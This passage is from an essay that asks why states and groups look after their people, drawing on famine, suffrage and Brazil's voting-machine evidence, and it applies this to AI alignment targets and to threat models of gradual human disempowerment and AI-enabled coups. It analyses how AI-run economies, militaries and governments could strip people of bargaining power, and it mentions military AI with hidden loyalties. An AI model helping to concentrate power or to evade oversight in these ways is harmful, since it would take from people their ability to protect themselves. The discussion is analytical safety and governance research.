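Critics of Sen mention Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where hunger killed people under elected governments, though experts disagree about whether either was bad enough to call a famine. Sen himself stressed a bigger limitation, which is that a country without famines can still have a high death rate. He and Jean Drèze calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had as many extra deaths every eight years as the Chinese famine had caused. Journalists can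 photograph a famine and an opposition can use it against the government, but both have less use for millions of children who are merely underweight.

### How selection between groups works

The selection explanation, on which groups that neglect their people die out or lose, could be true even if no ruler ever noticed what he needed. It would work like this:

1. Groups differ in some trait, such as how many children couples have or how hard the young men train to fight.
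2. The trait lasts, because children learn it from their parents and newcomers learn it from their neighbours.
3. The trait affects how fast a group grows, or how often it takes over its neighbours' land.
4. Over the generations the trait becomes more common, and so does anything that tends to go with it.

Wellbeing spreads in this way only if it helps with the third step. Suppose people in some villages marry late, have small families and rate their lives at 8 out of 10. In other villages, girls marry at fifteen and have as many children as they can, and people rate their lives at 3. Nobody moves or changes their ways, and the first kind of village grows by 10 per cent in each generation while the second grows by 30 per cent.

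| Generation | People in contented villages | People in harsh villages | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 1,611 | 3,713 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 2,594 | 13,786 | 3.8 |

Life has not got worse in any village, but the average person is much worse off because more people live in the harsh ones. The result would be similar if the harsh villages had families of ordinary size but better soldiers, and sometimes took over a neighbour's fields. Wellbeing would spread if the kinder villages had the advantage instead. Well-fed parents lose fewer children, and people may fight harder for a place they like. So tailcalled's claim depends on whether groups that look after their members have more children and win more wars.

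A population can grow even when its people live badly, as happened among slaves in the South. The enslaved population grew about as fast as the native-born white population, although its infants died at around three times the rate. Some of slavery's defenders took that growth as evidence that slaves lived well.

Selection between groups also has to be stronger than selection within them. A man who hides during a battle shares in the victory and is more likely than those who fight to survive and have children. Bravery can therefore become rarer within each group even while brave groups are winning, unless people punish shirkers or copy what most of their neighbours do.

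Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) tried to measure how fast selection between groups could be. They used anthropologists' records of small societies in New Guinea whose groups had fought one another until recently. Depending on the region, between about 2 and 31 per cent of groups disappeared in a generation. Usually the enemy left survivors, who scattered to live with relatives or friends in other groups. They concluded that a useful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

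A rough calculation shows why it takes so long. Suppose that 1 group in 100 has a custom that keeps it from ever failing, that 16 per cent of the other groups disappear in each generation, and that surviving groups of both kinds fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/0.84, or about 1.19, per generation. It has to grow 99-fold before half of all groups have the custom, which takes about 26 generations, or 650 years. Real customs would usually take longer to spread, because few are so useful.

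Selection this slow could have shaped very old habits, such as caring for the sick or sharing meat, but it can't explain most of the recent improvement in people's lives. Around 1800, more than four in ten of the world's children died before they were five, and now about one in 27 does. Few states disappeared because their children were dying. States learned about clean water and vaccines from one another, and copying spreads such improvements much faster than conquest does. People also move to places where life is better. Copying and migration both favour groups whose members live well, but they work because people can recognise a better life and want it, as the values explanation holds.

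### Wars and births today

There is no good data on whether happier nations win more wars, so political scientists' work on democracies has to serve as a proxy. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam looked at wars between states from 1816 to 1987. Democracies won 93 per cent of the wars they started and 63 per cent of those in which they were attacked, compared with 60 and 34 per cent for dictatorships. Reiter and Stam thought that elected leaders start only wars they expect to win, because they would lose their jobs after a defeat, and that soldiers from democracies show more initiative in battle.

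Alexander Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, objected that they had left out wars that ended in a draw and had grouped states that joined a war later with those in it from the start. When he counted draws and treated the late joiners separately, democracies were no longer reliably more likely to win. Voters' opinions can also push a leader into a bad war as well as keep him out of one. Downes described how President Lyndon Johnson sent large forces to Vietnam in 1965 while doubting that they could win, partly because he feared what would happen at home if he seemed weak.

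Even Reiter and Stam's figures would support tailcalled only indirectly. If elected leaders win because they pick weaker enemies, their victories are little evidence that their own people live well. Some states that treated their people terribly also won enormous wars. Stalin's government took grain from starving peasants in 1932 and 1933, and millions of them died. In 1945 the Soviet army captured Berlin, after a war that killed about 27 million Soviet citizens. Germany's government also treated its own people badly by the end, so the war did not pit a state that cared for its people against one that didn't. The Soviet Union also had more men and tanks than Germany, and a great deal of American help.

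Birth rates count more clearly against tailcalled's claim. Without immigration, a country needs about 2.1 children per woman to keep its population steady. In 2024 Norway had about 1.4, Finland less than 1.3 and South Korea about 0.75. In Chad and Niger, where many children still die young, women have around six. Equatorial Guinea and Cabo Verde, whose records on child health are so different, show the same contrast. Women in Equatorial Guinea have about four children. PRB's *International Data* gives Cabo Verde 12 births and 5 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, and Western Africa as a whole 33 births and 10 deaths. At those rates, without migration, Cabo Verde's population would double in about a century and the region's in about thirty years.

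Tailcalled's claim may have been true once. Gregory Clark and Gillian Hamilton (2006) found in English wills from around 1600 that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. When food is short, people who live better raise more children. That changed once women had schooling, paid work and contraception, and many chose to have fewer children. High welfare now usually means few births, but it doesn't have to. Israel is an exception among rich countries, with nearly three children per woman, and the Amish in North America have large families without seeming miserable.

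Rich countries can make up for low birth rates because their high standard of living attracts immigrants. This keeps their populations up, but it relies on people elsewhere to raise the next generation. Migration also means that a country that treats its people badly can lose them to its neighbours, which is the closest modern equivalent of tailcalled's mechanism. It works much faster than war, but only where people are free to leave.

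### Reforms that rulers did not need

Governments sometimes go to great trouble for people who are no use to them, so need can't explain everything. Britain's Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire, after more than a million people had signed petitions against it. The government paid the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of its normal annual spending, and paid the slaves nothing. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave slavery up because it was no longer profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were still prospering when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and most historians now think he was closer to the truth about 1807. Fear played a part in the 1833 vote, since tens of thousands of slaves had rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831. But most of the petitioners had no slaves to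 fear and nothing to gain. They wanted strangers to live better, which supports the claim that people value human thriving in general.

The American government needed even less from disabled people. A 1973 law banned discrimination against them in any programme that received federal money, but for four years officials put off issuing the rules needed to enforce it. In April 1977 protesters, many of them in wheelchairs, occupied a federal office in San Francisco for more than three weeks, until the government signed the rules. The Americans with Disabilities Act followed in 1990. Its supporters argued partly that it would help people off benefits and into jobs, but this usefulness to the state was probably not what motivated the 1977 protesters.

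Votes for women give a better test, because American states introduced them at different times. Grant Miller (2008) compared the states before and after the change. Politicians soon voted for more public health spending, local spending on it rose by about a third, and child deaths fell by 8 to 15 per cent. Women's work was no more useful to a state the year after they got the vote than the year before. States that gave women the vote early may have been more reform-minded in other ways, but this is unlikely to explain all of these changes, given their timing.

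Thomas Fujiwara (2015) found clearer evidence of something similar in Brazil. Voters used to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, and many who could barely read spoiled theirs by mistake. Electronic machines, which showed a photograph of the candidate, removed most of these errors. In 1998 there were only enough machines for the larger towns, so Fujiwara could compare towns just above and just below the size cut-off, as well as states where more or fewer people had used the machines. The machines in effect gave the vote to millions of mostly poor people. State governments then spent more on health care, and fewer poorly educated mothers had underweight babies.

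The machines made politicians depend on poor Brazilians' votes to win, without changing what poor Brazilians wanted or how much anybody needed their labour. The result fits both explanations, since politicians had come to need poor voters, and those voters used their power to get better health care. The vote would have done little for their babies if they hadn't cared about them, but before 1998 caring hadn't been enough.

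## What follows for aligning AI and the organisations that use it

AI may take over much of the work that governments and companies now need people to do. If people do well partly because they are needed, they would then be less protected, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner intended. The cases of self-harm and revenge also raise the possibility that people don't reliably want what is good for them. If so, an AI system or organisation that faithfully serves their preferences may still harm them.

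It is hard to deal with both worries at once. To protect people from their own wishes, a company or state would need some power to overrule them, and it would get that power just as it stopped needing them.

### One request and six targets

In "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, set out several things an AI system could serve. They include a person's revealed preferences, the preferences they would have if they were informed and rational, and their interests, meaning what is objectively best for them. Gabriel thought none of these was enough, because what suits one person may harm another. He argued for aligning AI with principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse.

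Others have since proposed different targets. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, want each system to follow norms for its role that the people it affects have agreed on. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a fixed minimum standard of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to help people flourish as well as keep them safe.

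Suppose a woman with anorexia asks an AI assistant to plan a stricter diet. She has told it that she is very thin and has fainted twice this month.

| Target | What the assistant would probably do |
|---|---|
| Revealed preferences | Write the diet, because she keeps choosing to eat less |
| Informed preferences | Estimate what she would want if she were well nourished and understood the danger, which for many patients is to eat more |
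| Interests or wellbeing | Refuse, and encourage her to eat and see a doctor |
| Agreed norms | Do what patients, families and doctors had agreed a good assistant should do |
| The fixed floor | Tell her the truth about the danger, and possibly write the diet as well |
| Flourishing | Support her recovery, if she has agreed to that kind of help |

Revealed preferences are a poor guide here, partly for a mathematical reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a common way for AI systems to infer what people want. It assumes that people usually choose what they value most but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(*βU*), where *U* is the option's value to the person and *β* measures how reliably they choose what they value. If the woman takes the smaller of two meals nine times out of ten, *β* times the smaller meal's extra value to her must equal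 ln 9, or about 2.2.

With *β* = 1, the smaller meal is worth 2.2 more to her than the larger one. But *β* = −1 fits her choices equally well, and it would mean that the smaller meal is worth 2.2 less to her and she keeps choosing the meal she values less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showing that a preference for simpler explanations can't settle which is right. Watching more of her meals wouldn't help either. The system needs other evidence, such as what she says about her eating on a good day.

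Asking users to rate the answers doesn't solve the problem. Many developers train chatbots on such ratings, so that answers people like become more common. Kazeev and Phan point out that people say they want accuracy and honesty but tend to reward answers that agree with them. The woman might well give the diet the highest rating for that reason.

An assistant that followed informed preferences would protect patients whose wish to starve comes from fear or from starvation itself. But it would have to guess what the woman would say if she were better nourished, and someone like E, who has admired thinness since adolescence, might still ask for the diet. Coherent extrapolated volition has the same difficulty on a larger scale.

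Agreed norms don't require the assistant to work out what each user really wants. A hospital's assistant and a sports coach's could follow different rules, and people who had recovered from anorexia could help to write both. Going by Tan and colleagues' interviews, they might agree that the assistant should refuse to provide the diet without lecturing her. Kazeev and Phan object that if the people negotiating hold harmful values, the agreement may endorse those values.

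### What the floor and flourishing would allow

Kazeev and Phan propose that an AI system should aim for competence, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They define competence by results, whether or not the user likes the answer. Local preferences still determine choices that don't breach the floor, such as how formal the system is or how much weight its career advice gives to family.

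The floor rules out helping the woman by giving her a diet that looks strict but contains more food than the assistant says. This might do her good, and a system trained only on outcomes could learn to do it, but Kazeev and Phan forbid such lies however beneficial they are. They do allow the assistant to choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor would.

It is less clear that the floor stops the assistant from writing the diet she asked for. Kazeev and Phan say the user's goal determines which results count, and her goal is to lose weight. An effective diet with an honest warning would be accurate, competent, honest and legal. They also treat health as the test of a medical recommendation and would keep existing safety rules against lawful but harmful answers, so the assistant would probably refuse in practice. But in that case the safety rules, or somebody's view of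 what is good for her, would be protecting her rather than the floor.

Laukkonen and colleagues start from what is good for people. They count health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships as parts of flourishing, and compare their proposal to psychology's expansion from studying only illness to also studying good lives. They also want users to decide what flourishing means for them. If the woman had asked the assistant to hold her to a recovery plan during a better week, it could refuse the diet on the basis of her own earlier request. Patients similarly write safety plans in advance of a suicidal crisis.

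E would never give that instruction. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that some people will want a system that simply obeys them, but require every system to be safe. So flourishing as E defines it gives no more protection than the floor does, and the decision again depends on a separate safety rule.

### Paternalism, legitimacy and cultural bias

An assistant that refuses a request for the user's own good is being paternalistic. Laukkonen and colleagues reply by distinguishing guidance that people have consented to from goals that experts impose on them. This is a good answer for anyone who consented in advance, but it doesn't help with E.

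A better defence in E's case may be that refusing to write her a diet is a small restriction compared with feeding someone by tube, since she can still look for one elsewhere. This defence gets weaker if most people come to rely on two or three AI systems for nearly all their information, because a refusal by all of them would be close to a ban.

Critics also ask who gave AI developers the right to choose a target, when preferences at least come from the public. Kazeev and Phan answer that majorities have often supported discrimination, so a fair process can still produce a bad rule. They also say current training doesn't represent the public anyway, because it reflects the views of whichever raters a company paid. They would publish the floor with their reasons and let anyone challenge it.

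That reply fairly criticises present training, but it doesn't make the floor democratic, since people who can challenge a rule may still have no power to change it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues handle this better, because they would have the people affected agree to the norms.

A third objection is that the floor is a Western idea presented as a neutral one. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of the floor comes from some tradition, but reply that each part of it can be judged by something other than popular opinion. Accuracy is judged against the facts and competence by results, and a system is honest when its statements match its own estimates. They define lawfulness as predictable rules that apply to everyone. People need these things to achieve almost any goal, whatever their culture.

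But this defence also exposes a gap. The floor deals with mistaken beliefs much better than with a wish to make people suffer, so people could still pursue a cruel goal under it. Kazeev and Phan justify the floor partly by listing popular values they find unacceptable, noting that hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions and that 67 countries criminalise gay sex. The accuracy rule would stop an AI system from calling homosexuality a disease, but it is hard to see which part of the floor would stop the system from helping a government enforce a cruel law openly and evenly.

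### Whether preferences make societies collapse

Kazeev and Phan also make a historical argument for the floor, claiming that human preferences "frequently drive societies toward dysfunction and collapse". The evidence they cite supports a weaker claim. One of their two main authorities, *Why Nations Fail* (2012) by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, blames small elites that set up institutions to enrich themselves at everyone else's expense. This is a reason to distrust rulers' preferences, but it gives little reason to distrust those of the people they exploit.

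Some of the survey evidence Kazeev and Phan cite shows how common or useful people think corruption is, rather than whether they want it. They report that about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say it is common to get a job through personal connections, and that 68 per cent of Europeans say bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Someone who hates corruption could agree with both statements. Their better evidence about preferences is that fewer than half of people in Iraq and Lebanon say it is never justifiable for an official to take a bribe. But Kazeev and Phan themselves call such attitudes rational adaptations to bad institutions.

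Kazeev and Phan's examples of collapse are mixed too. They say the Norse settlers of Greenland failed to adapt to a colder climate because they clung to European status goods and their identity as herders. But Dugmore and colleagues (2012), whom they cite for this, argue that the Norse adapted successfully to the Arctic and that the settlements ended for several interacting reasons, including cultural limits. Kazeev and Phan blame the Maya collapse on competition within the elite during a long drought.

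Kazeev and Phan have better evidence that values can outlast the institutions that produced them. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon (2011) found that Africans whose ancestors suffered most from the slave trades still trust other people less. In their appendices, Kazeev and Phan take the more careful view that values and institutions sustain each other. This is plausible, and if it is true, an AI system that repeats local opinion would hinder reform. But it doesn't show that people's preferences caused the trouble in the first place.

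The case for accuracy and honesty doesn't depend on this history, because a doctor who flatters patients is a bad doctor even in a stable country.

### How people could lose power without a revolt by machines

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever rebelled. Their argument goes roughly like this:

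1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. AI takes over more of that work, because firms and states that insist on using people fall behind those that don't.
4. Deliberate control then weakens as well. People without wages can't strike and have little to spend, and a government with automated police has less to fear from protests.
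5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
6. Eventually people can't command enough resources to protect themselves, and perhaps not even enough to live on.

The second step contains the dependence explanation, and their discussion of culture contains a version of the selection explanation. So far, ideologies that ruin their followers have tended to lose them, which limits the harm those ideologies can do. The Xhosa cattle-killing ended when the believers had almost no cattle left. AI systems could keep spreading and acting on a destructive idea after it had ruined the people who first believed it.

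Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, pay more attention to motives. They think states and companies look after ordinary people because those people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's job better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. In their scenario, a firm first stops hiring juniors, then lays off the ones it has, and later replaces their managers. Firms that refuse lose business to cheaper rivals.

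As this spreads, governments get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages, much like rulers who live off oil. Drago and Laine use schools as an example. Parents may always prefer human teachers, but a government that no longer profits from educated workers has less reason to pay for those teachers.

Drago and Laine argue that companies would not need ordinary people as customers, because they could sell to one another and to the very rich, who might want anything from settling Mars to ever more security for themselves. An economy can therefore be busy while producing little for people who have no money.

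Drago and Laine don't expect the threat of revolt to protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could spot rebels early and use drones against them. They do discuss Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's argument that credible threats of revolt explain why some oil-rich autocrats treat their people well. In Oman, for example, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010.

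### What the argument leaves out

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition, and that they include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline. In Jedlička's view, people respond to what they expect a technology to do as well as to what it has done. The expectation of being replaced could therefore cause serious conflict before AI can replace most people, and events could change course several times.

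The English riots before the Reform Act and the disabled Americans' occupation of a government office give this reply some support. But protesters usually win when those in power need something from them or fear them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce both the need and the fear. If they are right, resistance would have to come early. It might also be misdirected, since frightened people sometimes turn on a hated minority instead of on whoever is taking their jobs.

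Whether automation removes people's protection also depends on what AI is aligned to. If the systems running factories, police forces and ministries aimed at everyone's welfare, they would protect even people who were no use to anybody. The danger comes from systems that do what their owners want when those owners no longer need the rest of the population. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that each system could do its job as specified while society as a whole drifted away from human interests.

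Kulveit and colleagues call a society aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. By that standard, a society that supplied starvation diets and wars to people who wanted them would count as well aligned. But their argument about losing power doesn't depend on this definition, because people without power can't protect their welfare any better than they can get what they want.

### How much human work organisations still need

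Workers' share of income is the most widely reported sign of how this is going. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives the American figure. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, reports that this is the lowest since records began in 1947, down from 63.9 per cent in early 2000. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts the peak at 66.2 per cent, in late 1960. These figures cover businesses other than farms. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure, and reports that this year is on course to be the only one since 1929 in which workers got less than half of national income.

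AI can't have started this decline, which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates to 2001, according to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). The economist Gregory Daco says in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that the economy's recent productivity gains also came before any effect of AI. The share did drop by 0.9 points in one quarter this year, but that is too short a period to show a new trend.

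Pay is also an imperfect measure of how much organisations need their workers. Slave owners needed their workers badly and paid them nothing, so a fall in workers' share may only mean that they have less bargaining power. Crosby notes that unemployment is still relatively low, which suggests that American firms still need many people.

It is even clearer that governments depend on people. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. They suggest watching for changes in that share, since oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Armies still need people too. In 2025 Russia and Ukraine were both struggling to find enough infantry, despite using huge numbers of drones.

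The loss of dependence that these writers fear is still mostly a forecast. But waiting for figures to confirm it could be a mistake, because by then people would have lost much of their power to insist on new protections.

### Keeping some bargaining power

The simplest proposal is to keep people useful for longer. Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make workers more productive instead of agents that replace them. This would help even people who don't look after themselves, since an employer who needs a worker has a reason to keep that worker fit. But it would protect only people who can do useful work, and Drago and Laine expect it to gain time but not to last.

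Ownership could give people an income after their work has lost its value. Drago and Laine suggest a public fund that holds stakes in highly automated companies and pays part of its profits directly to citizens. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Eventually, each person might have an AI agent that earns money for them.

People could still lose most of their influence while getting richer. Suppose ordinary people and a few AI companies each own half of a country's wealth, and all of it earns 10 per cent a year. People spend most of their returns, so their wealth grows by 3 per cent a year, while the companies reinvest everything. After 30 years, people are 2.4 times as rich but own only about 12 per cent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues add that if the state hands out the money, it gains power over everyone who depends on the payments.

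Ownership also works less well if people's preferences are partly self-destructive. Someone with an addiction or in a manic episode might sell all their shares in an afternoon. Regular payments from shares that nobody can sell or borrow against would prevent that, but would give people less freedom. Neither arrangement would stop a vindictive person from using the money to hurt somebody.

Votes don't run out in this way, and women's suffrage and Brazil's voting machines both led governments to spend more on health. Kulveit and colleagues want faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that could argue for each person's interests. A delegate that followed its owner's revealed preferences would also argue for any grudge the owner held, so the choice of what to align AI to matters here too.

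Voters can also support a vengeful war, especially when somebody else will fight it. Talking first made the Slovak groups less destructive, so democracies might do better with more public discussion before such votes, and with some rights that a majority can't take away. Drago and Laine suggest a constitutional duty on governments to meet basic needs, which would cover people who neglect themselves, but somebody has to be able to make a government obey its constitution.

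This is why control over armed force may matter most. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that relies on human soldiers and police can't treat their families too badly, and that soldiers can refuse an order. Hitler's order to wreck Germany largely failed because the people who had to carry it out wanted to go on living there, a motive that automated demolition teams would have lacked.

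Kulveit and colleagues propose human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI may do by itself in certain fields. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues make more specific recommendations: military AI should refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, outsiders should check it for hidden loyalties, and no small group should control all of it.

Such limits mainly restrain whoever is in charge, so they depend less than ownership or voting does on ordinary people wanting what is good for them. They would do less against a cruel policy that most people supported, since human soldiers and guards have often carried out atrocities willingly. A country that kept people in its army while its rivals automated theirs might also lose a war. Governments would probably accept strict limits only if they could check that their rivals were keeping to them, and inspecting software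 is much harder than counting missiles.
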